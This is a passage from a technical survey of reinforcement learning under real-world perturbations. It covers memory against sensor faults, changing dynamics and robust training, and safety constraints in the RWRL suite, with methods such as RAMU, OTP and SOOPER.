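Memory helps against noise because errors in separate readings partly cancel. The average of n independent readings of a fixed quantity has a standard error of σ/√n, so it takes 100 readings to reduce noise from σ = 1 to σ = 0.1. A walking body moves during those 100 steps, so the agent has to combine old readings with a prediction of how the body has moved since, as the belief update does.

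The simplest form of memory is a stack of recent observations. DQN, an agent that learned Atari games from screen images, received the last four frames as its input. A stack of four is enough to handle the one-step faults of the Easy setting, but in the Hard setting, a sensor that sticks for ten steps fills the stack with the same outdated value.

A recurrent network instead carries a fixed-size list of numbers, the hidden state hₜ, from one step to the next. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates it by

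hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ,

where h̃ₜ is a proposed new state based on the latest observation, and the gate zₜ is a learned value between 0 and 1 for each number in the list. If the network learns to set zₜ close to 0 when a reading looks implausible, its earlier estimate survives the fault. Transformers look back over a fixed window of past inputs instead, as *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) explains.

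Recurrent agents can remember for much longer than the suite's faults last. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) tested recall with a task in which the agent sees one bit at the first step, then only zeros, and has to report the bit at the end. A GRU agent was always correct with gaps of up to 128 steps, and an agent with a linear recurrent unit (LRU) was always correct with gaps of up to 512. However, remembering one bit is far easier than tracking a moving body.

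They also trained agents on four Control Suite tasks, including walker walk, after hiding either all velocities or all positions. Across seven such versions, the GRU agent averaged a return of 843 and the LRU agent 832. They then repeated the experiment with recurrent networks that kept their random initial weights, so that the agents learned only how to read the memory. The GRU agent still averaged 773 and the LRU agent 792. Random recurrent weights evidently preserve much of the information the agent needs, so adding memory to a baseline takes little extra effort. They tested only recurrent agents on these tasks, so the results don't show how much worse an agent without memory would have done.

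Hiding a quantity permanently is also a different test from making sensors fail at random. According to *MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on robots with intermittent sensing, most earlier work assumes steady observations or adds synthetic noise without modelling outages that last for several steps. The RWRL suite is an exception, as it has offered outages of adjustable length since 2020. *MEMBOT* also cites a 2024 study in which recurrent policies beat both feedforward networks and classical filters under sensor failures.

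*From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) comes closer to simulating a dropped sensor. In one of its tasks, two or more agents cooperate using images and sound. After training, the researchers set one agent's sound input to zero at half of all steps. A recurrent world model maintained its estimate through the gaps, while a feedforward network lost track and did not recover. The feedforward network had not trained with such gaps, so it was at a greater disadvantage than the RWRL agents, which trained with the faults from the start.

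A world model can also help identify which sensors are faulty, because it predicts what each sensor should report. The agent in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) discounts sensors whose readings differ too much from the prediction. In a driving simulator with up to five failed sensors, this reduced the effect of the faults on the policy. A stuck sensor should be harder to catch this way than one that drops out, since its reading departs from the prediction gradually.

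Following an existing plan can also help when observations are missing. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) randomly withheld observations from controllers of a simulated robot arm. One controller continued with the actions it had already planned and succeeded in 48% of attempts on hard tasks and 57% on very hard ones. The paper reports a gain of roughly 22–31% over controllers that held still until the next observation.

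### What memory cannot restore

An agent can't use memory to recover information that never reached its sensors. As with delays, if random disturbances have occurred since the last valid reading, even the best policy has to guess the current state. An agent can infer a quantity it has no sensor for only if that quantity affects something it can measure. For example, it can easily estimate velocity from two successive positions. Position is harder to get from velocity, because the agent has to add up many small movements, along with their errors, from a starting point it may not know.

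*Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025) removed between one-third and two-thirds of a humanoid's 348 inputs but kept the positions, on the grounds that an agent without them would struggle to learn meaningful control. Wang and colleagues' results show that this is not always true. At least three of their seven versions hid the positions, and the GRU agent must have averaged more than 600 out of 1,000 on those to reach its overall average of 843. But none of their four tasks used a humanoid, and missing positions may matter more for a body that has to balance in three dimensions.

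An agent may not learn to use its observation history even when that history contains the information it needs. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) trained policies to cope with failing thrusters, an actuator fault rather than a sensor fault. At a severe fault level, four recurrent policies scored between 1.9% and 4.0%, no better than a feedforward policy at 4.8%. The paper's method, which gave the critic fault information during training that the policy never saw, scored 70.2%. A policy without memory scored 66.4% with the same critic, so nearly all of the gain came from better training feedback rather than memory.

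Memory also depends on training with similar faults. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) trained groups of recurrent networks to imitate 50 expert runs of a simulated half-cheetah, then shifted a sensor's readings, as might happen in a robot's joint after a hard impact. None of the groups could move with their weights fixed. When the networks adjusted their weights at every step, two groups recovered to near their original performance. The method also recovered from the complete loss of a sensor, and when readings drifted steadily from their true values, it helped the half-cheetah travel further before collapsing.

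## Dynamics that change over time

The machine an agent controls can change over time. Joints wear, loads shift and pumps lose efficiency, so the same action in the same state no longer has the same result. Researchers call this non-stationarity and often write the dynamics as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ), where θ stands for physical parameters such as the length of a pole or the damping of a joint. If an agent could observe θ, it could treat θ as part of the state, and the task would be an ordinary MDP again as long as each new θ depended only on the last one. Agents can seldom observe θ, so non-stationarity is closely related to partial observability, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat the two as one challenge.

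### Mismatch, redraws and drift

Changing dynamics can mean three situations that call for different abilities. In a train–test mismatch, the dynamics parameters θ have one value in training and another in testing, as when engineers install a simulator-trained policy on a real robot. With redraws, θ changes between episodes but stays fixed within each one, so an agent with memory can use the whole episode to estimate it. With drift inside an episode, θ changes while the agent is acting, as when a motor heats up, so the agent's earlier estimates go out of date.

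The Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) suite covers dynamics that differ between training and testing, and dynamics that are redrawn between episodes. Its "frequency" setting is the number of episodes between updates, so a pole keeps the same length for all 1,000 steps of an episode. The suite's stuck and dropped actions are the closest it comes to dynamics that drift within an episode.

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that can change parameters during an episode, deciding at every time step whether to do so. In the paper's example, the mass of a cart-pole's pole increases by 0.1 at each step, while gravity follows a random walk that updates every three steps. The paper classifies problems by what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change and whether it learns the new value. Researchers can leave the agent uninformed, tell it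 when something changes, or also tell it the size of the change. The manual for the RWRL suite lists no setting for telling the agent about changes. That suite had offered scheduled changes between episodes since 2020, though the paper describes NS-Gym as the first simulation toolkit designed explicitly for non-stationary MDPs.

### The RWRL schedules

The suite can change three or four parameters on each body. For cart-pole, these are pole length, pole mass and the damping of the hinge and slider, while for the legged bodies they are some mix of limb lengths, damping, ground friction, torso density and head size. A schedule determines how the chosen parameter changes at each update, within limits the researcher sets.

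| Schedule | What happens at each update | What it could imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The value stays where the researcher set it | A machine built off specification |
| Uniform | A fresh value, equally likely anywhere in the range | A fleet in which every robot differs |
| Random walk | A Gaussian step up or down from the last value | Changes in load with no trend |
| Drift | A random step in one direction, stopping at the limit | Wear that nobody repairs |
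| Cyclic | A random step in one direction, with a jump back to the start at the limit | Wear followed by repair |
| Saw-wave | Random steps up to the maximum, then down to the minimum | Seasonal warming and cooling |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the repair interpretation for the cyclic schedule themselves. They ran experiments with only the uniform and cyclic schedules, using one parameter per body and four ranges of increasing width:

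| Body and parameter | Listed default | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole length | 1.0 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.3–3.0 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.225 | 0.225–0.25 | 0.225–0.4 | 0.15–0.55 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Quadruped, shin length | 0.25 | 0.25–0.3 | 0.25–0.8 | 0.25–1.4 | 0.25–2.0 |
| Humanoid, joint damping | 0.1 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.4–1.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

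The combined benchmark uses the first three ranges for its Easy, Medium and Hard settings.

The researchers chose parameters that they expected to change the best policy, which is sensible for a stress test. But three of the four are lengths, which don't increase with wear. A quadruped whose shins may be eight times their normal length resembles a different robot more than a worn one. Varying friction and damping, which do change with use, would have made the cyclic schedule more realistic.

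The humanoid's ranges have a different problem. They vary joint damping, a resistance that grows with the speed of the joint, and only the widest range includes the default value, at its edge. On the listed figures, the Easy range of 0.6 to 0.8 starts at six times the default. A humanoid in the Easy setting therefore never has its default damping, and even the mildest perturbation is a larger change than those numbers suggest.

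Dulac-Arnold and colleagues kept these figures in the journal version, but the default may be wrong. DeepMind's *humanoid.xml*, a model file distributed with MuJoCo and based on the Control Suite's humanoid, sets damping to 0.2 on 12 joints and to 5 on the nine joints of the hips and abdomen, so no joint is at 0.1. The RWRL suite may load a different file, but if its humanoid is similar, a single value of 0.7 would stiffen the knees and arms and greatly loosen the hips. Either way, the humanoid's performance loss under this perturbation is not comparable with cart-pole's, whose ranges all contain the normal pole length.

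### What changed physics did to the agents

In their first experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG on each nominal task until it converged, then changed one physical parameter at a time and measured the return. In many cases the policy failed completely. The drop in return depended heavily on which parameter they changed.

Basic physics explains some failures. A pendulum's swing time grows with the square root of its length, so a pole of length 3.0 takes about 3.2 times as long to swing as a pole of length 0.3. The force needed to steady one may be badly wrong for the other. D4PG was trained on only one length, so its training never rewarded it for handling others.

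In the second experiment, D4PG and DMPO trained from the start with a parameter that changed every episode. Both learned more slowly as the parameter's range widened, on all four bodies and under both schedules. They did not fail outright, but this experiment tested something different, because the agents had practised on the whole range.

The cyclic schedule was meant to let agents follow slow change, but the published settings make that unlikely. For pole length, the schedule's standard deviation is 0.02 in the narrowest range and 0.2 in the widest. If each change is the absolute value of a Gaussian draw, the average change is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, and a full cycle of wear lasts about 13 to 18 episodes. D4PG learns from a store of its last two million time steps, or 2,000 episodes, which contains more than 100 complete cycles. DMPO's store is half that size and contains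 more than 50. Both agents were therefore always learning from a mixture of new, half-worn and worn machines, much as they did under the uniform schedule.

The suite also allows updates every 100 episodes. At that rate, a cycle would span all or nearly all of the agents' stored experience, which would better test whether an agent can keep up with wear.

### Three ways to respond

*Prepare for the worst.* A robust MDP replaces the single transition function p with a set 𝒫 of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. The agent maximises the return it would get from the least favourable member:

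J(π) = min over p in 𝒫 of Eᵖ[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The policy then has a guaranteed minimum return on every system in the set, but the agent gives up return on ordinary systems to protect itself on a system it may never encounter. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that such policies tend to be overly conservative and mention "soft-robust" variants that relax the objective.

The calculation is also hard, because the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, meaning that no known efficient method solves every case (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024, *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*). Most researchers avoid this by assuming rectangularity, which lets an imaginary opponent choose the worst transition for each state and action independently. The assumption makes exact solutions possible for small problems, but it also prepares the agent for systems that can't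 exist. For a cart-pole, the opponent could make the pole long on its way up and short on its way down.

Their own method, EWoK, imitates the opponent by sampling. From each state and action, it draws several possible next states from a noisy simulator, then picks one with probability proportional to e^(−v/κ), where v is the state's estimated value and a smaller κ makes the opponent harsher. Given two candidates with values 10 and 8, it picks the worse one 88% of the time with κ = 1 and 55% with κ = 10. Any standard algorithm can learn from the resulting transitions. But the method needs a simulator that can repeat the same step several times from the same state, which a physical machine can't do. In walker run, EWoK scored lower than the ordinary agent on the nominal task but higher once the researchers shifted the mean of the action noise.

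*Train on variety.* Domain randomisation replaces the minimum with an average. Before each episode, the simulator draws θ from a distribution ρ, and the agent maximises

J(π) = E over θ drawn from ρ of [return of π on the system with parameters θ].

Training under RWRL's uniform schedule is the same procedure Duan and colleagues had already used in 2016 to vary cart-pole's pole length. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues present it as a difficulty because they score the agent during training. A roboticist, however, would accept slower learning if it produced a policy that worked on a machine whose dimensions were uncertain.

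Domain randomisation works with standard algorithms, but someone must choose the parameters and their ranges. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real machine, and one that is too wide may force a memoryless policy into a poor compromise. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) points out that many simulators also don't expose every parameter that matters, or use equations too simple to describe the real variation. It instead disturbs the humanoid's joint torques directly, by amounts that depend on the body's state, so that training includes effects that no adjustable parameter could produce.

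System identification trains a policy to estimate the current parameters θ from experience and adjust its behaviour to them. This can avoid the compromise of a single fixed policy, but the agent needs memory or must keep learning after deployment, and it performs worse until it has enough evidence. How quickly it gets that evidence depends on the parameter. An agent can estimate a pole's length from a few swings, but one that slips on 5% of its steps waits 20 steps on average for a single slip.

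### When the worst case and the average disagree

An example shows how the three responses can lead to different choices. An agent must reach a goal at the far side of a cliff. The short route takes five steps along the edge, with a probability θ of falling on each step. Arriving this way is worth 100 and falling is worth 0, so the short route has an expected value of 100(1 − θ)⁵. A detour away from the edge is always worth 70. The designer knows only that θ lies between 0 and 10%.

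| Choice | Average, all θ equally likely | Worst case, θ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 78.1 | 59.0 |
| Detour | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Learn θ first, then choose | 79.8 | 70.0 |

Domain randomisation with a uniform distribution picks the short route, because its average of 78.1 is higher than the detour's 70. A robust MDP picks the detour, because the short route's worst case is only 59. An agent that knows θ takes the short route whenever θ is below about 6.9%. Its average is 1.7 points higher than the short route's, so finding out θ raises the average only if doing so uses up less than 1.7 points. Knowing θ doesn't improve on the detour's worst case.

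With either objective, the designer still has to judge how much the real system might vary, and the range they choose can change the result. If θ might be as high as 20%, the average value of the short route falls to 61.5, and the detour becomes the better choice under domain randomisation too.

Wang, Gadot and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world with a cliff, where the agent sometimes slips and moves in an unintended direction. Under the best policy for the nominal slip rate, the agent walked beside the cliff despite a small risk of falling, while the best policy for the worst case kept it away from the edge. EWoK learned a policy close to the cautious one using only samples from the nominal system.

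### Learning while the system drifts

An agent that keeps learning as its environment changes has to decide how much to rely on old data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that learn a model of the dynamics and plan with it, in systems that change between episodes. If the agent fits its model to all the data it has recorded, old data bias the predictions towards dynamics that no longer apply. The model's estimated uncertainty also shrinks as data accumulate, because the estimate assumes that the system has stayed the same.

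They make this precise for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ together with an uncertainty σ. For dynamics fₙ in episode n and data going back to episode m, the prediction error is, with high probability, at most

βσ + ξ × (‖fₘ₊₁ − fₘ‖ + … + ‖fₙ − fₙ₋₁‖).

The first term covers what the agent hasn't yet learned, and more data reduce σ. The sum measures how far the system has moved since episode m, so keeping older data increases it. The multiplier ξ also grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of episodes kept. Under steady drift, doubling that number therefore multiplies the second term by at least 2.8. The actual error may be much smaller than this bound, but the bound shows why keeping all past data eventually stops helping.

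Iten and colleagues test two simple remedies on a pendulum whose maximum push drops sharply partway through training. One empties the data store at regular intervals, and the other keeps only the most recent episodes. Both versions recovered their performance, but the same algorithm failed to adapt when it kept all its data. They judge success by dynamic regret, the sum over episodes of the gap between the agent's return and the return of the best policy for that episode's dynamics. A single fixed target, like the R\* in the RWRL regret measure, would be unfair here because a weakened pendulum may not be able to reach the old score.

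Deleting old data is wasteful if old conditions return, as they do after every repair in a cyclic schedule. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) creates this case by varying a hidden parameter along a noisy sine wave. Because the parameter returns to similar values, an agent has to adapt to the present dynamics without losing what it learned about earlier ones. The paper contrasts this setup with most earlier work on continual learning, in which tasks change abruptly.

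Agents also have to keep exploring to notice when a better action becomes available, but in a stable system the extra randomness from exploring only lowers the return. *Tracking Drift* (2026) therefore adjusts the policy's randomness to the amount of change. The alternative is to detect each change explicitly, but the paper argues that detectors are often too complex to build into real-time control, even though some have theoretical guarantees.

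An older solution from control engineering is the adaptive controller, which adjusts its own parameters during operation to cancel the effect of changed dynamics. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a tutorial, combines one with a locomotion policy trained by SAC. The policy stays fixed after training and supplies the complicated walking behaviour, while the controller compensates for changes in the body. This avoids retraining a large network as the dynamics change, but the tutorial offers it as an illustration and leaves open whether updating the SAC policy would work better.

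Most of this work measures only return, and *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) notes that methods for learning under safety constraints generally assume the system does not change.

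## Safety constraints and the trade-off with task reward

A change in the machine an agent controls can make the agent unsafe as well as less effective. A policy that kept a robot's joints below a safe speed may exceed that speed once the robot is worn, even if the policy's return hardly changes. Researchers in this area therefore measure safety separately from reward, most using the constrained MDP.

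A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions cₖ(s, a) to an ordinary MDP, with a limit Vₖ on the total of each. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise R(π) subject to Cᵏ(π) ≤ Vₖ for k = 1, …, K,

where R(π) is the expected return and Cᵏ(π) is the expected total of cost k. That total may be a plain sum, a discounted sum or an average per step.

A penalty in the reward works differently. It subtracts each cost from the reward at a fixed price λ, so the agent accepts any violation that earns more than the price. A constraint sets the permitted amount of cost and leaves the price open. The most common way to solve a constrained MDP, Lagrangian relaxation, searches for the right price:

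min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [R(π) − λ(C(π) − V)].

The algorithm repeatedly improves the policy using the current penalty weight λ, then raises λ if the cost is above the limit or lowers λ if the cost is below.

A limit on the expected number of violations per episode is weaker than what most people mean by "safe". For example, a policy with no violations in half its episodes and 200 in each of the others satisfies a limit of 100.

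### The limits in the RWRL suite

The suite's constraints are yes-or-no checks at every step. Cart-pole has three, where x is the cart's position and θ is the pole's angle from upright:

| Constraint | Satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Track position | x lies between a left limit and a right limit |
| Acceleration | The cart's acceleration is below a maximum |
| Pole speed near balance | θ is larger than a set angle, or the pole's angular speed is below a maximum |

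The third check can fail only when the pole is near upright, since any speed passes at other angles. The published formulas for acceleration and pole speed lack absolute-value signs, probably by oversight. Taken literally, they would allow any acceleration in one direction.

The walker, quadruped and humanoid all have limits on joint angles and speeds, and a check that the torso is upright. The walker also has a check for dangerous falls, and the quadruped has a limit on the force on its feet. The humanoid has both, and its fall check measures the forces on its head and torso. All these limits protect the robot from damaging itself, but researchers can add others. By default, the agent's observation includes the result of every check.

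Yes-or-no checks ignore severity. A cart one millimetre past the track limit counts the same as a cart one metre past it.

One number, the safety coefficient, sets how strict the limits are. At 1, the suite applies its standard limits. Lower values narrow the safe range, and according to the manual, a value of 0 probably makes the task unsolvable.

### Agents that ignored the limits

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues first trained agents that received no reward for respecting the constraints, and counted their violations at coefficients from 1.0 down to 0.1. The published curves show more violations as the coefficient falls. This is expected, because the agents had no reason to avoid violations and a lower coefficient sets stricter limits, which classify more of the same behaviour as unsafe.

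On cart-pole, agents violated the safety constraints more often while swinging the pole up than while balancing it. Swinging it up requires speed and room to move, while balancing it takes only small corrections. An average over the whole episode can therefore hide a dangerous start. In a 1,000-step episode, an agent that breaks a limit on each of the first 100 steps and never again has a violation rate of only 10%.

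### Mixing safety into the reward

In a second experiment, the agents earned a mixed reward at each step,

rₘ = (1 − α) r_b + α r_c,

where r_b is the task's own reward, r_c is the number of constraints satisfied at that step and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues fixed the safety coefficient at 0.5 and tried six values of α. As α rose, the agents soon began to respect the constraints, but a heavy weight quickly reduced their performance on the task itself.

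Suppose a cart-pole agent can behave in two ways. The careful way earns a task reward of 0.5 per step and satisfies all three constraints. The fast way earns 0.9 but breaks the track limit. With α = 0.2, the mixed rewards are

careful: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.00
fast: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.12.

The agent chooses the fast way and breaks the limit at every step. It switches to the careful way only when α exceeds about 0.29.

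That threshold depends on how the suite scales r_c. The formula uses the number of constraints satisfied, but according to the manual, the suite rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1. If it uses the fraction of constraints satisfied instead, the threshold rises to about 0.55. At α = 0.5, the agent would still choose the violation, which scores 0.78 against 0.75 for the careful way. With the count, it would choose the careful way.

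A constraint can also make a particular mix of the fast and careful ways the best choice, which a fixed weight can't. Suppose the agent can switch freely between the two ways and the limit is 100 violations per 1,000-step episode. The best policy uses the fast way for 100 steps and the careful way for 900, for a task return of 540. With the mixed reward, the agent gets a task return of 900 with 1,000 violations when α is below the threshold, and 500 with none when α is above it. At the threshold, the two ways score equally.

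At α = 1, the agent gains no extra reward by attempting the task. A cart that stands still in the middle of the track with its pole hanging down satisfies all three constraints and earns the maximum mixed reward.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues conclude that reasoning about constraints explicitly is better than adding them to the reward. Their results show the weakness of a fixed mixture of task reward and constraints, but they did not train an agent on the constrained problem for comparison.

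### What the combined benchmark leaves out

The Easy, Medium and Hard settings of the RWRL suite's combined benchmark include neither the safety constraints nor the mixed reward, so the benchmark does not test safety together with delays and noise. The software does let users combine them, and a code example in the manual loads cart-pole with constraints and a 20-step action delay.

The omission matters because a delay makes a limit harder to stay within. At 50 decisions a second, a cart moving at one metre per second travels 40 centimetres before a command delayed by 20 steps takes effect. To stay on the track, the agent has to brake earlier or move more slowly, and noisy position readings would force it to leave an extra margin. Scores from testing each perturbation alone don't show how much return the agent loses by leaving those margins.

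Later researchers did combine the suite's constraints with one other perturbation, altered physics.

### Learning the price of a violation

Researchers needed agents that could handle a limit on the original machine before they could ask whether a policy stays safe on a changed one. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies limits that someone has set wrongly. For example, a manager may ask that a measure of product quality not drop by more than some percentage, without knowing whether that is achievable. If no policy can meet the limit, the cost stays above it and the penalty weight λ keeps rising, until avoiding cost far outweighs task reward in the agent's objective.

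The MetaL method treats the limit as soft, meaning that a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic. At each update, it adjusts the learning rate of λ, which controls how quickly λ changes, to reduce the critic's prediction error on data held back from training.

Calian and colleagues compared MetaL with three versions of D4PG on the four tasks from the 2020 experiments. One version ignored the constraints, one used a fixed λ, and one learned λ at a fixed rate. They report that MetaL balanced return and violations better than all three, whether or not the limits were achievable. They varied the limits and the safety coefficient but not the robots' physics.

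### Limits that hold on a changed machine

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) took a policy that D4PG had learned under a constraint and ran it on cart-pole, walker and quadruped tasks with altered physics. The changes affected both the policy's return and its ability to satisfy the constraint.

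Their remedy combines the constrained MDP with the robust MDP. For an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible dynamics and a cost limit β, the agent solves

max over π of [min over p in 𝒫 of Eᵖ(return)] subject to max over p′ in 𝒫 of Eᵖ′(cost) ≤ β.

The dynamics that are worst for return (p) may differ from those that are worst for safety (p′). For example, a heavy pole might lower the return most while a light one causes the most violations, so the policy has to handle both. A second version uses the worst case only for the constraint and maximises the return under the nominal dynamics. It suits systems in which changes in the dynamics harm safety much more than performance.

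If the limit applied to the average across machines rather than to each machine, a policy with 80 violations on a short pole and 120 on a long one would meet a limit of 100, even though the machine with the long pole exceeds it.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested six combinations of robot, constraint and altered parameter. On cart-pole swing-up, for instance, they limited the pole's speed near balance and changed its mass or the damping of the slider. On walker walk, they limited joint speeds and changed the length of the torso or thigh. They built robust versions of D4PG and DMPO and compared them with two kinds of baseline. One respected the constraint only under nominal dynamics, and the other was robust only in its return. They measured return, how far the cost exceeded its limit, and a score that combines the two. The versions with a robust constraint did better than the baselines across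 the six tasks.

### Robustness from a single training environment

Robust training usually needs a simulator with adjustable physics. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that could also learn from data collected on one real machine. Their method, RAMU, takes each recorded step from state s to state s′ and invents five alternative outcomes,

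s + (s′ − s)(1 + x),

where x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each part of the state. If a joint's speed rose from 1.0 to 1.1, the alternatives would lie between 1.08 and 1.12.

RAMU then ranks the five outcomes from worst to best and averages their values, giving worse outcomes more weight. With the published settings, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. RAMU ranks and averages the outcomes separately for reward and for cost, so the outcome with the highest expected cost counts most towards the safety estimate. The agent does not have to experience the alternative outcomes.

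They trained policies for a million steps on each of five tasks, with five random seeds, and allowed 100 violations per 1,000-step episode. The trained policies then faced altered versions of the robots:

| Task | Constraint | Safety coefficient | Altered parameter | Training value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Track position | 0.30 | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 |
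| Walker walk | Joint speed | 0.25 | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Walker run | Joint speed | 0.30 | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Quadruped walk | Joint angle | 0.15 | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 |
| Quadruped run | Joint angle | 0.30 | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 |

These changes are more realistic than the widest ones in the 2020 experiments. For example, a denser torso could represent a quadruped carrying a load.

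*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a stricter method, OTP. RAMU draws its alternative outcomes at random, while OTP trains two small networks to find harmful ones, one for changes that lower the return and the other for changes that raise the cost. The networks can alter recorded steps by only about 2% on average, but can concentrate the changes where they do the most damage. As in RAMU, the altered steps affect only the agent's value estimates.

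The baselines in both papers build on CRPO, a constrained learning algorithm. At each update, CRPO improves the return if the estimated cost is within budget and otherwise reduces the cost. Domain randomisation trains on the middle half of the test range, or in a second version on a parameter that stays fixed in the test, such as pole mass instead of pole length. Adversarial training lets an opponent trained to maximise cost take over the agent's actions 5% or 10% of the time. In the table, reward and cost are relative to plain CRPO:

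| Method | Tests within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO alone | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training, 5% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial training, 10% | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

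An ordinary safe learner stayed within budget in only about half of the tests, so keeping to a limit on the training machine is little evidence that a learner will do so on a slightly different one. Domain randomisation gave the highest reward but helped very little when it varied the wrong parameter. Most of RAMU's improvement came from the invented outcomes. Weighted equally, they raised the share of safe tests from 51% to 74%, and giving bad outcomes extra weight added another six points.

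OTP is about as safe as the stronger form of adversarial training and earns clearly more reward, but it still exceeded the safety budget in 13% of tests. Queeney and colleagues point out that each method is designed for a particular set of environments, so it can't be expected to be safe in every test.

The safer methods also earned more reward, partly because these averages cover altered machines, where an unprepared policy becomes less safe and earns less reward. On the original machine, OTP usually earned less than plain CRPO.

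Queeney and Benosman tried four safety coefficients between 0.15 and 0.30 for each task and kept the strictest one at which CRPO still matched the return of an agent with no constraint. On the two running tasks, they kept the coefficient that left the smallest gap. The results therefore show how well methods stay safe when safety requires little loss of return on the original machine. They are much less informative about tasks where every gain in safety requires a large loss of return.

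Making RAMU more cautious, by moving its invented outcomes further from the recorded ones, kept policies within the safety budget more reliably but lowered their reward.

### Safety while the agent is still learning

All these scores measure trained policies, but a robot that learns while operating can also damage itself before it reaches a safe policy. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues stress that constraints matter during exploration too, but their published curves show violations only after training has converged. Even an agent that reached but never exceeded its limit of 100 violations per episode would commit 100,000 violations in a million training steps.

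The method that produces the best final policy may perform poorly during training. On the quadruped tasks, adversarial training produced policies with almost no violations on the altered robots, but it had the highest cost in training because the opponent was designed to cause violations. OTP had the lowest training cost of the methods compared. But it has no mechanism to stop a dangerous action, and Queeney and colleagues say they do not directly address safe exploration.

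Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do address it. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. Possible ways to train one include RAMU and SPiDR, a 2025 method for safe transfer from simulators that RobustRLlib later tested. As SOOPER learns on the real system, it lets a new policy act only while

cost so far + γᵗ × (pessimistic estimate of the cost to come) < budget.

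The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then hands control to the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 100 and the agent has already used 60, leaving 40. Ignoring the discount, the agent can take the action if the estimate is 30, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 45.

SOOPER gets its estimate from a learned model of the dynamics and adds a cost wherever the model is uncertain. It hands over often early in training. As it collects data, the model's uncertainty falls and the new policy can act for longer. SOOPER also rewards the agent for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, so the agent gradually discovers more safe behaviour.

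An agent can come to rely on a fallback of this kind instead of learning to respect the limits, a risk that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn of with separate safety controllers. SOOPER discourages this during practice in its learned model. A practice run ends when the cautious policy takes over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. The agent therefore gains by finding a safe route that avoids the takeover.

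Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within budget in every training episode. The proof requires a starting policy that is safe under all the dynamics the agent initially considers possible, and a model whose uncertainty estimates always cover the true dynamics. The experiments use a group of neural networks as the model and estimate its uncertainty from how much the networks disagree. This disagreement is not guaranteed to be large enough to cover the model's errors, so the evidence for safety in practice comes from the experiments.

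The researchers tested SOOPER on five tasks from the RWRL suite, SafetyGym (simulated navigation around hazards) and a simulated race car. For each task, the cautious policy came from a simulator with different physics. The baselines were CRPO, a Lagrangian method and SAILR, an earlier algorithm for safe exploration, and all three started from the same cautious policy as SOOPER. The researchers recorded the highest cost at any point in training, which is a stricter test than the cost of the final policy. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks, and its return matched or beat that of every baseline that also stayed within budget. In a separate test, SOOPER learned cart-pole swing-up from camera images, kept the cart within its track limits and came close to the best possible return.

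They also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Across five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its safety budget throughout. The car made 60 decisions a second, with random disturbances and with delayed controls and position measurements. This was only one task on one car, but it tested delay, noise and safety together, which the RWRL benchmark never did.

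## What agents lose when the perturbations are combined, and what memory and planning recover

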